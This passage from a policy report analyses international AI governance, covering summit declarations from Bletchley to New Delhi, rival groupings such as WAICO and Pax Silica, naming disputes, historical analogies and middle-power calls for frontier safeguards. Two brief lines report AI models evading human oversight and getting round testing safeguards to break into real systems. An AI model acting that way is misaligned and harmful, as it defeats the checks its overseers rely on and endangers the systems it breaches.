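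Excluded states may also reject the result. China's complaint about a club of wealthy nations applies fairly well to the G7. Yet Brookings reports that participants in its July meeting described WAICO as having no Western members and few African ones. They also worried that WAICO and Pax Silica would together further divide AI governance into two camps. Universal membership does not guarantee legitimacy either. ITU's AI for Good Global Commission, launched in July with heads of state and technology executives, drew an open letter protesting that it had no members from civil society or universities.

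The two older cases suggest when the founders of a small forum can dictate terms to later members. The United States and the European Community could do so because every exporter needed their markets, but the states that controlled the seabed authority could not because they needed the absent countries' money and technology. A frontier AI safety body that began without one of the United States and China would be closer to the seabed authority. It could write its rules sooner, but it would probably have to reopen them to bring in the missing government, whose companies build many of the models the body was meant to cover.

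## Choosing the issue and the wording so that others can join

A government that cannot move a negotiation to a friendlier body can still change what the negotiation is about. Political scientists call this "framing". A sponsor defines the problem so that more states, or different ones, have a reason to take part, and then looks for wording they will all sign.

### Four ways to define the problem

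Calls for safety rules appeal mainly to governments that worry about dangerous models but have few companies building them. Before the UN General Assembly in September 2026, more than 20 countries, most of them European, called for binding safeguards on frontier models, according to Khaama Press' *Trump Says US Will Officially Rename AI as ‘Super Intelligence’*. The United States and China, whose companies would have to change the most, did not join.

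Proposals about development attract far more states, as support for China's UN resolution on capacity building showed. A developing country can hope to get training or equipment from such a resolution, and a rich one can usually support it without promising a specific sum.

The American-led AI Opportunity Statement frames AI as a market opportunity, which appeals to governments that want investment and American technology. It also puts growth ahead of strict regulation, which makes it awkward for a government that is planning binding rules.

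Nearly every government likes the word sovereignty, but they use it to support different policies. White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that a prosperous future depended on "sovereign nations that adopt superintelligence" and not on a global regulator (MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*). China uses the word to argue that no foreign power should choose another country's path in AI. President Emmanuel Macron of France wants independent models so that countries do not become dependent on the major powers, Khaama Press reports. The Atlantic Council says that some American partners favour domestic suppliers in public procurement or restrict where companies may store data, which makes it harder for American firms to sell there. These governments could all sign a text endorsing sovereignty and still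 disagree about policy, including which countries' chips to buy.

### Vague wording and linked issues

Suppose a draft requires an outside test of every model above a fixed size, and six states would sign it. Each would test ten models a year, for a total of 60 tests. If the sponsor changes the duty to "appropriate testing", 20 states sign. The vaguer text produces more testing only if those states average more than three tests each a year. If a state runs no tests, nobody can accuse it of breaking its word. A state that runs ten may also cut back when it sees how little testing the others do.

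Vague wording does less harm if somebody can settle its meaning later. WTO judges did this in Peru's complaint about sardines, when they decided what it meant to use a standard "as a basis" for regulation. Summit declarations on AI have no such judge. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 uses "appropriate" nine times, including in governments' promise to identify and understand frontier risks and "as appropriate act" on them.

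A sponsor can also link issues, so that states with little interest in one part of a text sign to get another. The agreement then depends on every part of the bargain. A state that agreed to test its models in return for training from donors has a reason to stop testing if the donors cut that training, as with any club benefit. States that joined for the training may also make little effort to check whether others are testing.

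The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how long such a link can last. In 1995 its members made the treaty permanent, and as part of the bargain they adopted a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. No such zone was created, and twenty years later a conference to review the whole treaty ended without an agreed document because members could not agree on how to convene talks about the zone.

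### "Super intelligence"

A recent dispute over what to call AI is a small example of vague wording. On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the General Assembly that the word "artificial" made AI "sound fake", and that he hoped other countries would say "superintelligence" instead. The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* reports that an executive order made the new name official American usage. The State Department told diplomats to use it in all communications, according to an email obtained by the Associated Press and reported by the Greek site Reporter.gr.

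The White House said that President Xi Jinping had agreed to the term (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Shortly before, Reporter.gr had noted that Xi had not commented on it publicly and that his interpreters still used "artificial intelligence".

In October American officials pressed for the term "super intelligence" in a statement by the steering committee of the International Monetary Fund. Germany's finance minister, Lars Klingbeil, said he would keep calling it artificial intelligence, and one proposal was to use "new technology" instead (Financial Express, *IMF urges India, US, and China to build guardrails*). The members settled on "advanced intelligence technologies" (The Straits Times, *IMF members call for more support amid war shocks, ‘advanced intelligence’ risks*). A commentary in Arab News, *The battle to define AI is really a battle for power* (2026),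 argues that governments agree more easily on a category than on a definition, because a category can include opposing views.

The ten governments that signed the San Francisco Declaration in November found another solution. The text uses Washington's term, "super intelligence", and a footnote, reproduced by Tulsa Today, lets the others keep theirs by explaining that for some participants it means "artificial intelligence". The footnote does not identify those participants.

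The same month, the choice between "AI" and "SI" was one of the disputes that delayed a joint text at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Taiwan's delegation warned against seeing these disputes simply as a contest between America and China, according to UDN's *APEC「深圳展望」出爐 提供應鏈韌性、AI合作等方向* (2026). China, the host, called the result an "Outlook" instead of the usual "Declaration". ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026) notes that the leaders did little more on AI than praise APEC's efforts to advance discussions.

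Loose naming does little harm in texts like these, which set no tests or limits. It could matter in a safety agreement, because "superintelligence" already has a narrower meaning. In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. If states promised to report serious incidents involving super intelligence, one government could apply the duty to every chatbot and another could argue that it covered no existing system.

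### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits that began at Bletchley Park are the clearest example of a changing frame, because four successive hosts each wrote a text about much the same technology.

| Summit | Frontier risk in the main text | Signatories | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Warning of catastrophic harm; promise to study the risks | 28 countries and the EU | Russia |
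| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | Promise to work out thresholds for severe risks | 27 countries and the EU | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Praise for the two earlier summits; no warning of catastrophe | 61, including the EU and the African Union | United States, Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | None | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Nigeria, Türkiye, Pakistan, South Africa |

Britain convened the first summit to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the participants recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and welcomed help for developing countries to build AI capacity. The declaration records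 that New Zealand joined in October 2024.

Far fewer governments backed a second Bletchley text. On the summit's last day, ten countries and the EU, but not China or India, supported cooperation with ten AI companies on testing (UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023)).

The same ten countries and the EU issued the leaders' declaration in Seoul six months later. A larger group of ministers promised that by the Paris summit they would work out the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe. Their examples of such risks included a model helping someone build biological or chemical weapons and a model evading human oversight. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, separately promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

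Governments did not agree on any thresholds in Paris. France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit, and its statement was about inclusive and sustainable AI. The British government said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions of national security. It denied following Washington.

The United States gave no detailed explanation for refusing to sign the Paris text. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry" and that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. He also warned other governments against working with authoritarian regimes on AI. Vance objected to the kind of rules that such texts might lead to, whereas Britain had complained that the text did too little on security.

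The New Delhi summit was the first of the AI summits held in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). India widened the agenda to include AI's uses in development, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), the text published by the Indian embassy in Belgrade, does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". In the section on "secure and trusted AI", the participants recognise the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures". The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration.

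The United States, Britain, China and Russia all signed. Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) counted 86 countries and two organisations when the summit closed. The embassy lists one more country, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a later total of 91 countries and organisations, so some absentees in the table may have signed since.

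Companies' promises changed along with the declarations. In New Delhi, the first of two voluntary commitments by AI companies was to produce evidence on how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*.

### Did wider membership weaken the safety text?

Across the four summits, the stronger texts had fewer signatories. Seoul's text made the most specific promise and had the fewest countries, while New Delhi's made no promise on frontier risk and had the most. The two Bletchley texts are a better comparison, because the same host produced them within two days, so neither a change of government nor a new agenda can explain the difference. But the organisers chose whom to invite to the testing session, so the smaller number of countries there shows that they wanted a small group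 for that work, not that China or India would have refused.

The new members are less likely to have caused the later decline. Of the 28 countries that accepted Bletchley's warning about catastrophe, 26 are on the New Delhi list. Most of the newcomers have no frontier developers and would have lost little by endorsing the same warning. Drafters probably had most reason to worry about the American signature, since Washington had rejected a milder text than Bletchley's a year before New Delhi.

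Changes of government explain at least part of this. The Biden and Sunak governments, which signed at Bletchley, had both left office before the Paris summit, and President Trump had revoked Biden's main order on AI safety in his first week. Britain's behavior is harder to explain, because it refused to sign in Paris on the grounds that the text had too little on security, then signed a text in New Delhi that was no more demanding. It made the same choice as the United States at both summits, which fits the suspicion that it was following Washington, though its priorities may simply have changed. It renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit.

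The hosts also wanted different things. France wanted investment in its AI industry, and India wanted a summit useful to developing countries. Other governments had meanwhile become less interested in regulation. The Atlantic Council describes a general shift among America's partners towards using AI for growth, and cites the EU's proposal to delay parts of its AI Act.

A draft circulated in Brussels nine days before the New Delhi declaration helps a little in choosing between these explanations. Its security section is identical to the final one, and it has blank lines for the signatories' names (Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration (New Delhi, 18-19 February 2026)* (2026)), so India did not give up safety wording in the last nine days to win signatures. But the draft had already been revised, and earlier versions may have contained more safety wording.

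The trade-off looks real for specific commitments such as testing. It does not explain why even an acknowledgement of catastrophic risk disappeared. The change in Washington and the hosts' priorities explain that better.

Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. It signed at both Bletchley and New Delhi, so one cannot infer from its record which model it will follow. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he will use Britain's G20 presidency that year to push for international AI standards, Khaama Press reports. The United States might accept some language on risk. At the APEC summit, Trump called for care in managing the technology's "bad elements" but said he opposed any "globalist regulation" (Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*). If Geneva matches New Delhi's membership and restores the Bletchley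 warning, that would be good evidence that the breadth of membership did not keep the warning out at New Delhi.

### Drug patents and the Doha Declaration

In 2001 developing countries persuaded all WTO members to agree to a specific text by framing the issue in a new way. The WTO's patent agreement, TRIPS, required members to grant patents on medicines for at least 20 years. Governments could issue compulsory licences, which let another company make a patented drug without the owner's consent, but the United States often pressured countries that tried to use such exceptions. American officials and drug companies treated patents as property and described copying as piracy.

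The AIDS epidemic made that frame harder to defend. South Africa passed a law in 1997 to obtain cheaper medicines, and about 40 drug companies sued. In February 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered to sell the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières a year's supply of combination AIDS drugs for $350 per patient, when the patented versions cost more than $10,000 in rich countries. The companies dropped their case in April amid worldwide protests. Two months later the United States withdrew a WTO complaint about Brazil's patent law.

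Zimbabwe, speaking for the African members of the WTO, asked for a special meeting on patents and access to medicines, which took place in June. By September about 60 developing countries supported a draft stating that nothing in TRIPS should prevent governments from protecting public health. The United States, Switzerland, Japan and others offered a narrower text that stressed the value of patents.

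In *Reframing the Issue* (2006), the political scientists John Odell and Susan Sell argue that the coalition succeeded because it and its allies in campaigning groups presented TRIPS as a threat to public health, which won over journalists and voters in the rich countries. The US response to an unrelated crisis also helped. After letters containing anthrax killed several Americans that autumn, the US health secretary threatened to override Bayer's patent on an antibiotic unless the company cut its price. This made it awkward for Washington to tell African governments that they could not do the same for AIDS drugs.

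The United States also tried to divide the coalition. It offered to give the poorest countries an extra ten years, until 2016, before they had to protect drug patents, and to temporarily refrain from bringing WTO cases against sub-Saharan African countries over their AIDS measures. Neither offer covered Brazil or India. Timothy Crawford considers this kind of selective accommodation the most effective, but the coalition held together.

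The members needed one another more than the Latin American states that left the G20 after Cancún had needed their partners. Most African countries had no factories that could make the drugs, so freedom from WTO cases would have helped them little if India could not keep exporting. But a Central American government could benefit from a trade agreement with Washington whatever happened to Brazil. Campaigners were also watching the talks closely, and an African government that accepted a separate deal would have had to defend it at home during an epidemic.

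The coalition could also withhold its consent to a new round of trade talks. The United States and the European Union wanted to launch the round at Doha in November, two years after an attempt in Seattle had collapsed, and they needed consensus to do it. On 14 November all 142 members agreed that TRIPS "does not and should not prevent" measures to protect public health. They confirmed that each government could decide when to grant compulsory licences and what counted as a national emergency. The poorest countries got their extension to 2016 without having to leave the coalition.

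The ministers postponed part of the problem. TRIPS limited compulsory licences mainly to supplying the domestic market, which did not help countries without a drug industry. The ministers promised a solution by the end of 2002, but that December the United States alone blocked a compromise because it wanted to restrict the arrangement to certain diseases. Members agreed on a procedure in August 2003, but it was so cumbersome that only Rwanda is known to have imported medicines under it, from Canada in 2008 and 2009. Meanwhile, the United States wrote stricter patent rules into bilateral trade agreements.

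Governments made more use of the clear parts of the declaration. In a study of medicine procurement, Ellen 't Hoen and colleagues (2018) found 100 cases between 2001 and 2016 in which governments had granted or moved to grant licences of this kind.

### How far AI resembles the Doha case

Access to AI is the closest parallel. Developing countries are a large majority in the UN, have a moral argument that is easy to explain, and can turn to China for open-weight models much as African countries turned to India for generic drugs. A coalition that includes both suppliers and users of such models would be hard to divide for the same reason.

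This tactic is much less promising for limits on frontier models. At Doha, governments agreed to let one another do something, so no signatory had to change its own behaviour. A safety agreement would require the United States and China to stop doing things they do now. The AIDS campaign could also point to millions of sick people and a drug with a known price, while the worst harms that frontier models might cause have not happened.

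An AI summit also gives a dissatisfied coalition less leverage than a trade round, which poor countries could block when rich ones wanted it. Each government at a summit chooses whether to sign, so refusing only removes a name from the list. When the United States and Britain refused in Paris, 61 others still signed. A coalition that wanted stronger safety wording would need to withhold something else that Washington or Beijing values, such as minerals, market access or votes on another subject.

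## How smaller and middle-sized states respond

Few governments have enough minerals, customers or allied votes to make Washington or Beijing change a text on their own. The others can still choose among four main ways of dealing with the two powers.

| Choice | What it requires | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Align with one side | A large partner that values the state and keeps its promises | A change of policy by the partner, or retaliation by its rival |
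| Hedge between them | Staff and money for two sets of ties, and technology that works with both | An exclusivity demand, or incompatible standards |
| Bargain as a group | A common position and something the dominant states need | Separate offers to individual members |
| Set rules for its own market | Customers that companies cannot afford to lose, and officials who can enforce the rules | Late standards, withheld products or trade threats |

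The Philippines is nearly aligned with the United States. It belongs to Pax Silica but not to WAICO, has a defence treaty with the United States, and disputes parts of the South China Sea with China. But alignment does not guarantee access to technology. When the United States applied export controls to two Anthropic models in June 2026, customers in allied countries lost access too.

That risk is the main argument for hedging. Suppose an American supplier gives a state a benefit of 10 a year, and the state sees a one-in-five chance of losing it. A Chinese supplier kept in reserve costs 1 a year and would provide a benefit of 6 if the American one were cut off. Relying on the American supplier alone is worth 8 a year on average, and keeping both is worth 8.2. Hedging is worthwhile whenever the chance of a cut-off is above one in six. If Washington reduces the benefit to 9 for states that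 hedge, keeping both is worth 7.4, and hedging is worthwhile only if the chance is above two in seven. But a government threatened with this penalty may also decide that a cut-off is more likely than it had thought, which gives it more reason to hedge.

### ASEAN's division over WAICO

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has eleven members, and by September 2026 they had made several different choices.

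| Position | ASEAN members |
|---|---|
| Signed the WAICO agreement on the first day | Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar |
| Joined WAICO two weeks later | Brunei, Vietnam |
| Joined Pax Silica | Philippines, Singapore |
| Neither | Thailand, Timor-Leste |

The Business Times' *What the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization means for businesses* attributes the split at the signing to different development needs, regulatory priorities and technology partners, and finds no clear division into camps. Indonesia's explanation supports this. Its coordinating minister for economic affairs, Airlangga Hartarto, said WAICO was "not necessarily at odds" with Pax Silica because the two had different priorities (Starr, 2026, *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group*). Another Indonesian official described WAICO as a route to "equitable technology transfer". JPNN's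 *Susul Arahan Presiden Prabowo, Indonesia Resmi Bergabung dengan AI Waico* reports that the government also wanted to take part directly in global AI governance.

Indonesia calls its foreign policy "free and active", meaning that it joins no bloc but works with all of them. Its recent trade agreement with the United States could make this harder. *Indonesia's AI ambitions test US-China balancing act* (Yuniar, 2026) reports that the agreement requires Indonesia to consult the United States before entering digital trade pacts that could jeopardise American interests. Indonesia could reply that WAICO is not a trade pact, since it sets no tariffs or rules for digital commerce. But Yuniar also cites analysts who warn that membership could limit Indonesia's access to American models. China, meanwhile, wants more than Indonesia's signature. *China urges Indonesia to back global AI initiative amid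 US rivalry* (Sajid, 2026) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi asked Indonesia in August for strong support for the organisation.

Singapore was a founding member of Pax Silica and has been invited to join WAICO. Josephine Teo, its minister for digital development and information, told Parliament on 9 September that ASEAN had no position on either grouping and that Singapore would consider the invitation alongside its other ties with China (The Straits Times' *Singapore considering invitation to join China-led AI bloc* (2026)). She thought comparing the initiatives one-to-one was less useful than looking at Singapore's whole relationship with each partner. She added that nobody could yet be sure which standards bodies would have more influence. Most companies in Singapore also operate abroad, so the government wants compatible standards.

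Analysts quoted in 商傳媒's *新加坡擬入中國主導AI組織 專家憂恐引美國科技制裁報復* (2026) see gains and risks for Singapore in joining WAICO. Miguel Alberto Gomez, a researcher in Singapore, said WAICO could give the country technology it cannot develop at home and reduce its dependence on the United States. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist, thought membership would give Singapore a larger say in governance standards if WAICO proved active and independent. The main risk is that Washington might restrict Singapore's access to American technology.

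Singapore does not appear to have joined since, as WAICO still had 38 members in November, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*.

ASEAN lost a chance to bargain as a group when its members split. Before July, they could have jointly asked China for a fixed number of training places, or for a voting rule that protects small states, in return for joining. Once five had signed, the others had less to offer. Chinese officials had lobbied ASEAN governments heavily and offered "exclusive privileges" for early support, according to a South China Morning Post report that The Straits Times relays. If the report is right, China used the kind of separate offers that make a common position hard to keep.

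ASEAN decides by consensus, which makes common positions difficult on any subject that divides China and the United States. In 2012 its foreign ministers failed to issue a joint statement for the first time in 45 years, after Cambodia, the chair that year, which had close ties with China, resisted wording on the South China Sea. ASEAN does better with voluntary technical work. It published a guide to AI governance in 2024, and its secretary-general expected a regional AI safety network to start by early 2026 (Malay Mail (2025)). Members could share test results through such a network without having to side with China or the United States.

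### India's ties to both sides

India belongs to Pax Silica, signed the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026, and is in the Quad with the United States, Japan and Australia. But it also belongs to BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation alongside China and Russia, and in July 2025 it joined a BRICS leaders' statement that put the UN at the centre of AI governance. *Geopolitics of AI Standardisation and its Impact on Fundamental Rights* (Tripathi, 2025), a master's thesis, calls India's role "strategic bridging" and notes that India is also a participating member of SC 42, with a vote on ISO/IEC's AI standards.

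India has so far stayed out of WAICO, China's new AI institution, although it was a founding member of the China-led Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. The bank has lent India billions of dollars, while WAICO has no comparable fund. India also does not need China to give it a voice on AI, since it hosted the New Delhi summit and secured signatures from both China and the United States there. India and China also have an unresolved border dispute, and India has banned many Chinese apps since soldiers died in a clash in 2020.

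Pax Silica fits a more immediate aim for India, which is subsidising a domestic chip industry and needs foreign equipment, investment and customers. India was not among the seven founders in December 2025 but had joined by July 2026.

India hedges mainly through older groupings that cover many subjects, so it can cooperate with China on trade or development without endorsing a Chinese AI organisation. That would protect it from the exclusivity demand in the leaked American letter, at least as Reuters described it. American pressure has not ended India's other ties. In August 2025, days after Washington raised tariffs on most Indian goods to 50 per cent, Prime Minister Narendra Modi went ahead with an earlier plan to attend a Shanghai Cooperation Organisation summit in China.

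India can do this because both sides want access to its market and engineers. A smaller country that joined the same groups could still have less protection from retaliation.

### The European Union's route

No EU country signed the WAICO agreement in July, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*. The EU and several of its members have joined Pax Silica, but the EU's most ambitious response to China and the United States is to regulate its own market of about 450 million people.

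The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets broad requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It leaves much of the detail to CEN and CENELEC, two private federations of national standards organisations. Once the European Commission accepts one of their standards and cites it in the Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. This also applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe, so they too have a reason to follow the European standard.

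The Commission therefore wants control over documents that it does not write. Hennessy and Mügge, in *European standardization in flux*, used policy documents, observation and ten interviews to study how it gets that control. The Commission has formal powers over the European bodies but relies more on persuasion and support to influence ISO and IEC. Its officials also took an unusually active part in working-group discussions about AI, especially on fundamental rights. Hennessy and Mügge warn that such intervention could damage the legitimacy of European standard-setting. Other governments might reasonably doubt that a text shaped by Commission officials is neutral technical advice.

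The joint CEN and CENELEC committee missed the April 2025 deadline for the standards, which the Commission had requested in May 2023. In October 2025 the two bodies shortened their procedure by giving the six most delayed drafts to a small group of experts and allowing publication after a successful enquiry vote, without a second ballot. They hoped to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026.

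The EU then postponed the duties themselves. The rules for uses such as recruitment, originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The amending law took effect six days before the first deadline, on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission justified the delay mainly by the missing standards, but these may not have been the only reason, since European companies and the American government had also pressed for looser rules.

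International standards have filled part of the gap. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, almost two years before the European draft on quality management reached its enquiry vote. CEN and CENELEC could not simply adopt the international text for the AI Act, because it helps an organisation manage its own risks, while the Act protects people's health, safety and rights. Companies that already hold a certificate for the ISO standard may prefer to make small additions to their existing system rather than set up a separate European one.

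Europe can influence ISO and IEC through its national bodies' votes. In the ballot discussed earlier, nine votes against out of 32 were enough to defeat a draft. A dozen EU national bodies voting together could therefore block an AI standard, though they would need another dozen supporters to pass one. They do not always vote together. France and Germany, for example, split over Office Open XML.

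A second route is through companies. The legal scholar Anu Bradford argues in *The Brussels Effect* (2020) that firms apply EU rules worldwide when separate versions of a product would cost more. This works less well for AI models than for chemicals or cars, since a developer can switch off a feature in Europe or release it there later. Meta withheld some models from the EU in 2024 and refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, so the EU has some influence over frontier developers even without a finished technical standard.

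Europe's position is strongest where a company needs one certificate for a physical product, and where the European standard exists before rivals have settled on another. The delays have weakened the second advantage. They also give China more time to supply texts that Europe needs. Chinese experts led work on an ISO/IEC data standard that EU bodies have reportedly used.

### The High Ambition Coalition in Paris

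At the climate talks of December 2015, smaller states tried to change what large ones would accept. Developing countries usually negotiated through the G77 and China, a group of more than 130 states. They agreed that rich countries should do more, but disagreed about how much large developing countries should do. Small island states wanted strict limits on every major emitter, while China and India wanted to keep a clear distinction between developed and developing countries.

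Tony de Brum, foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, began holding private meetings of ministers from rich and poor countries in mid-2015. The group went public in Paris on 8 December, when the EU and 79 African, Caribbean and Pacific countries announced common aims. The United States joined the next day and Brazil on 11 December. The group called itself the High Ambition Coalition and claimed more than 100 countries, but it had no formal membership and submitted no joint draft.

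| Aim | Result in the Paris Agreement |
|---|---|
| A legally binding agreement | A treaty, but each state chooses its own target and has no legal duty to achieve it |
| Recognition of a 1.5°C limit | A goal of staying well below 2°C and "pursuing efforts" towards 1.5°C |
| Regular reviews | New national pledges every five years |
| One system for tracking progress | Common reporting rules, with flexibility for developing countries that need it |

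De Brum's supporters say that vulnerable states drew the large ones in. The strongest evidence is the temperature goal. Small islands had campaigned for 1.5°C since before the Copenhagen summit of 2009, where they won only a promise to consider it later. The EU and the United States had built their policies around 2°C, yet both accepted the lower figure in Paris. The island states had no comparable economic power, so their moral claim and allies probably mattered. Timothée Ourbak and Alexandre Magnan's *The Paris Agreement and climate change negotiations* (2018) also credits small islands with a large influence on the result.

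Critics such as the campaign group Third World Network saw the coalition as a rich-country effort to split the developing countries. The EU had similarly worked with island states and the poorest countries at Durban in 2011 to press China and India to accept a future agreement covering all countries. According to an American diplomatic cable from February 2010, later published by WikiLeaks, the EU's climate commissioner said that the small islands "could be our best allies" because they needed finance. When the coalition went public in Paris, the EU promised €475 million for climate action in the African, Caribbean and Pacific countries. The United States announced the next day that it would double its grants for adapting to climate change.

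Rich members also protected themselves on the points that would have cost them most. The United States insisted on a statement that the agreement's article on climate damage created no basis for liability or compensation. On the final day it objected to wording that rich countries "shall" set economy-wide targets, and the organisers changed "shall" to "should". A coalition led wholly by vulnerable states would probably not have chosen the liability statement or the weaker verb.

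The two readings are compatible, because members could join for different reasons. Aid cannot explain why the islands wanted 1.5°C, since they had asked for it for years, but it may explain why some governments appeared beside the EU that week. The split in the G77 was limited. Brazil's move left China and India more exposed, but no country left the group, which kept negotiating jointly over finance. China and the United States had agreed a year earlier on a formula for their different responsibilities, and much of it went into the Paris text. An agreement was therefore likely even without de Brum, though its goal might have been weaker.

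Countries' pledges under the Paris Agreement were less ambitious than its text. The UN's environment agency estimated at the time that the pledges would still allow warming of around 3°C or more. The United States has since left the agreement twice, most recently in January 2026.

### Middle powers and frontier AI

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, tried to build a similar coalition on AI in September 2026, when they launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which called for safeguards on frontier models. Stubb's office counted 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch (*Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026), including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Another nine countries signed soon afterwards, according to The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence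 Wong*.

The leaders in Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) want companies to test frontier models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They also want governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They asked UN members to consider an institution that could set standards, help verify compliance, and bring governments together when a model crosses a capability threshold. The article notes that the call is not binding and does not define those thresholds.

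Stubb personally prefers a UN body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but he wants to leave other options open so that governments do not reject the idea merely because of the UN. Støre would also like the G7 and the British presidency of the G20 to take it up. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* relays both men's interviews with Politico.

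Singapore went further a week later. According to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan proposed exploring a UN framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties and leaves details to later agreements. He said it was "too late to call for a halt" because of superpower rivalry and the money at stake. He wanted comparable tests and quick reporting of incidents across borders, and argued that states without advanced models also needed a meaningful role.

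The signatories include Kazakhstan, which belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica, and Kenya and South Africa, which are WAICO members. This mix supports the call's claim to speak for more than one camp. But the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were absent at the launch, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). DCNews also lists Italy and Poland as absent.

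The missing countries matter most for control of models. American companies build the strongest models, and Chinese companies build most of the leading open-weight ones. Britain and France, where Google DeepMind and Mistral have their headquarters, would have brought more of the remaining expertise. Canada, Germany and the United Arab Emirates have their own developers, but none at the frontier.

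The signatories have more power over chips, though they would find it hard to use. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, which a commentary in La Verità overlooks when it says that Europe lacks its own chips, infrastructure and models. The Netherlands signed the call and could in principle refuse export licences for the machines. But they contain American parts, so Washington also has a say over their export. The main buyers are in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, so a Dutch embargo would hurt friendly countries before it restrained any AI developer, and Washington could retaliate.

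The signatories' most practical leverage is access to their markets. If they made their tests a condition of sale, developers would have to choose between testing and losing customers in Germany, Canada, Australia and elsewhere. The European Commission's president signed, but trade and AI rules need the support of EU governments, including some that did not sign. Companies might also release models late in the participating countries, whose own businesses would then fall behind.

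Another weakness of conditions of sale is that they apply when a company offers a model to customers, so they may not cover a model that escapes its limits during testing in another country. The leaders cited recent cases in which AI programs got round testing safeguards and broke into real systems, including the breach of Hugging Face in July.

De Brum also started from a better position. The American government wanted a climate agreement in 2015 and joined his coalition before the talks ended. Stubb hopes that both Washington and Beijing will see guardrails as in their interest, but the Trump administration opposes global regulation of AI, so he cannot count on the United States to join him.

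The signatories have since turned to a smaller project. After a virtual meeting of the leaders in October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a pilot scheme to share reports of AI failures and near misses, as aviation authorities do. The scheme could begin without American or Chinese approval. The AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models sold in Europe to report serious incidents to the Commission, so the group would have some information about American models. The Commission would need confidentiality arrangements with countries outside the EU before it could pass them sensitive reports. Reports of near misses inside a company's laboratory would remain harder to obtain, unless the company chose to share them or its government required it to.

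## What makes a frontier AI safety agreement hold or fragment

A handful of countries could start a scheme for sharing reports of AI failures, because each would learn something even if the rest stayed away. A limit on training powerful models would be harder to start this way, since the few states that accepted it would fall behind the others. In terms of the two situations modelled earlier, sharing reports is mostly a coordination problem, while limiting training requires restraint that puts a state at a disadvantage.

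| Possible commitment | What a member gains by breaking it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A common method of testing models | Very little, since nobody could compare its results with others' | Choosing the method |
| A common format for incident reports | Very little | Agreeing on definitions |
| A duty to report every serious incident | It hides weaknesses and avoids embarrassment | Getting honest reports |
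| A duty to test before release | A head start of weeks or months | Making everyone accept the delay |
| A limit on training or release | Possibly a lasting lead | Making restraint worthwhile |

A commitment can also change from one kind to the other. Engineers may agree on a test method fairly quickly while nothing depends on the result. If governments then decide that a model must pass the test before release, the choice of test determines whose models are delayed, and every developer has a reason to reopen the debate over the method. Agreeing on the test first only helps if states do not expect that requirement to follow.

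Five conditions matter most for the costly commitments.

### Who is inside, and who can check

A frontier AI safety agreement needs both the United States and China as members, because they have the leading developers. If only one joined, its companies would be restricted while their main competitors were not. Recruiting other states still helps, because developers could otherwise move their training to a country outside the agreement. A rival could make such a move possible by persuading a single energy-rich state to stay out. The agreement could be written to take effect only once both the United States and China had ratified it, but either could then block it by not ratifying.

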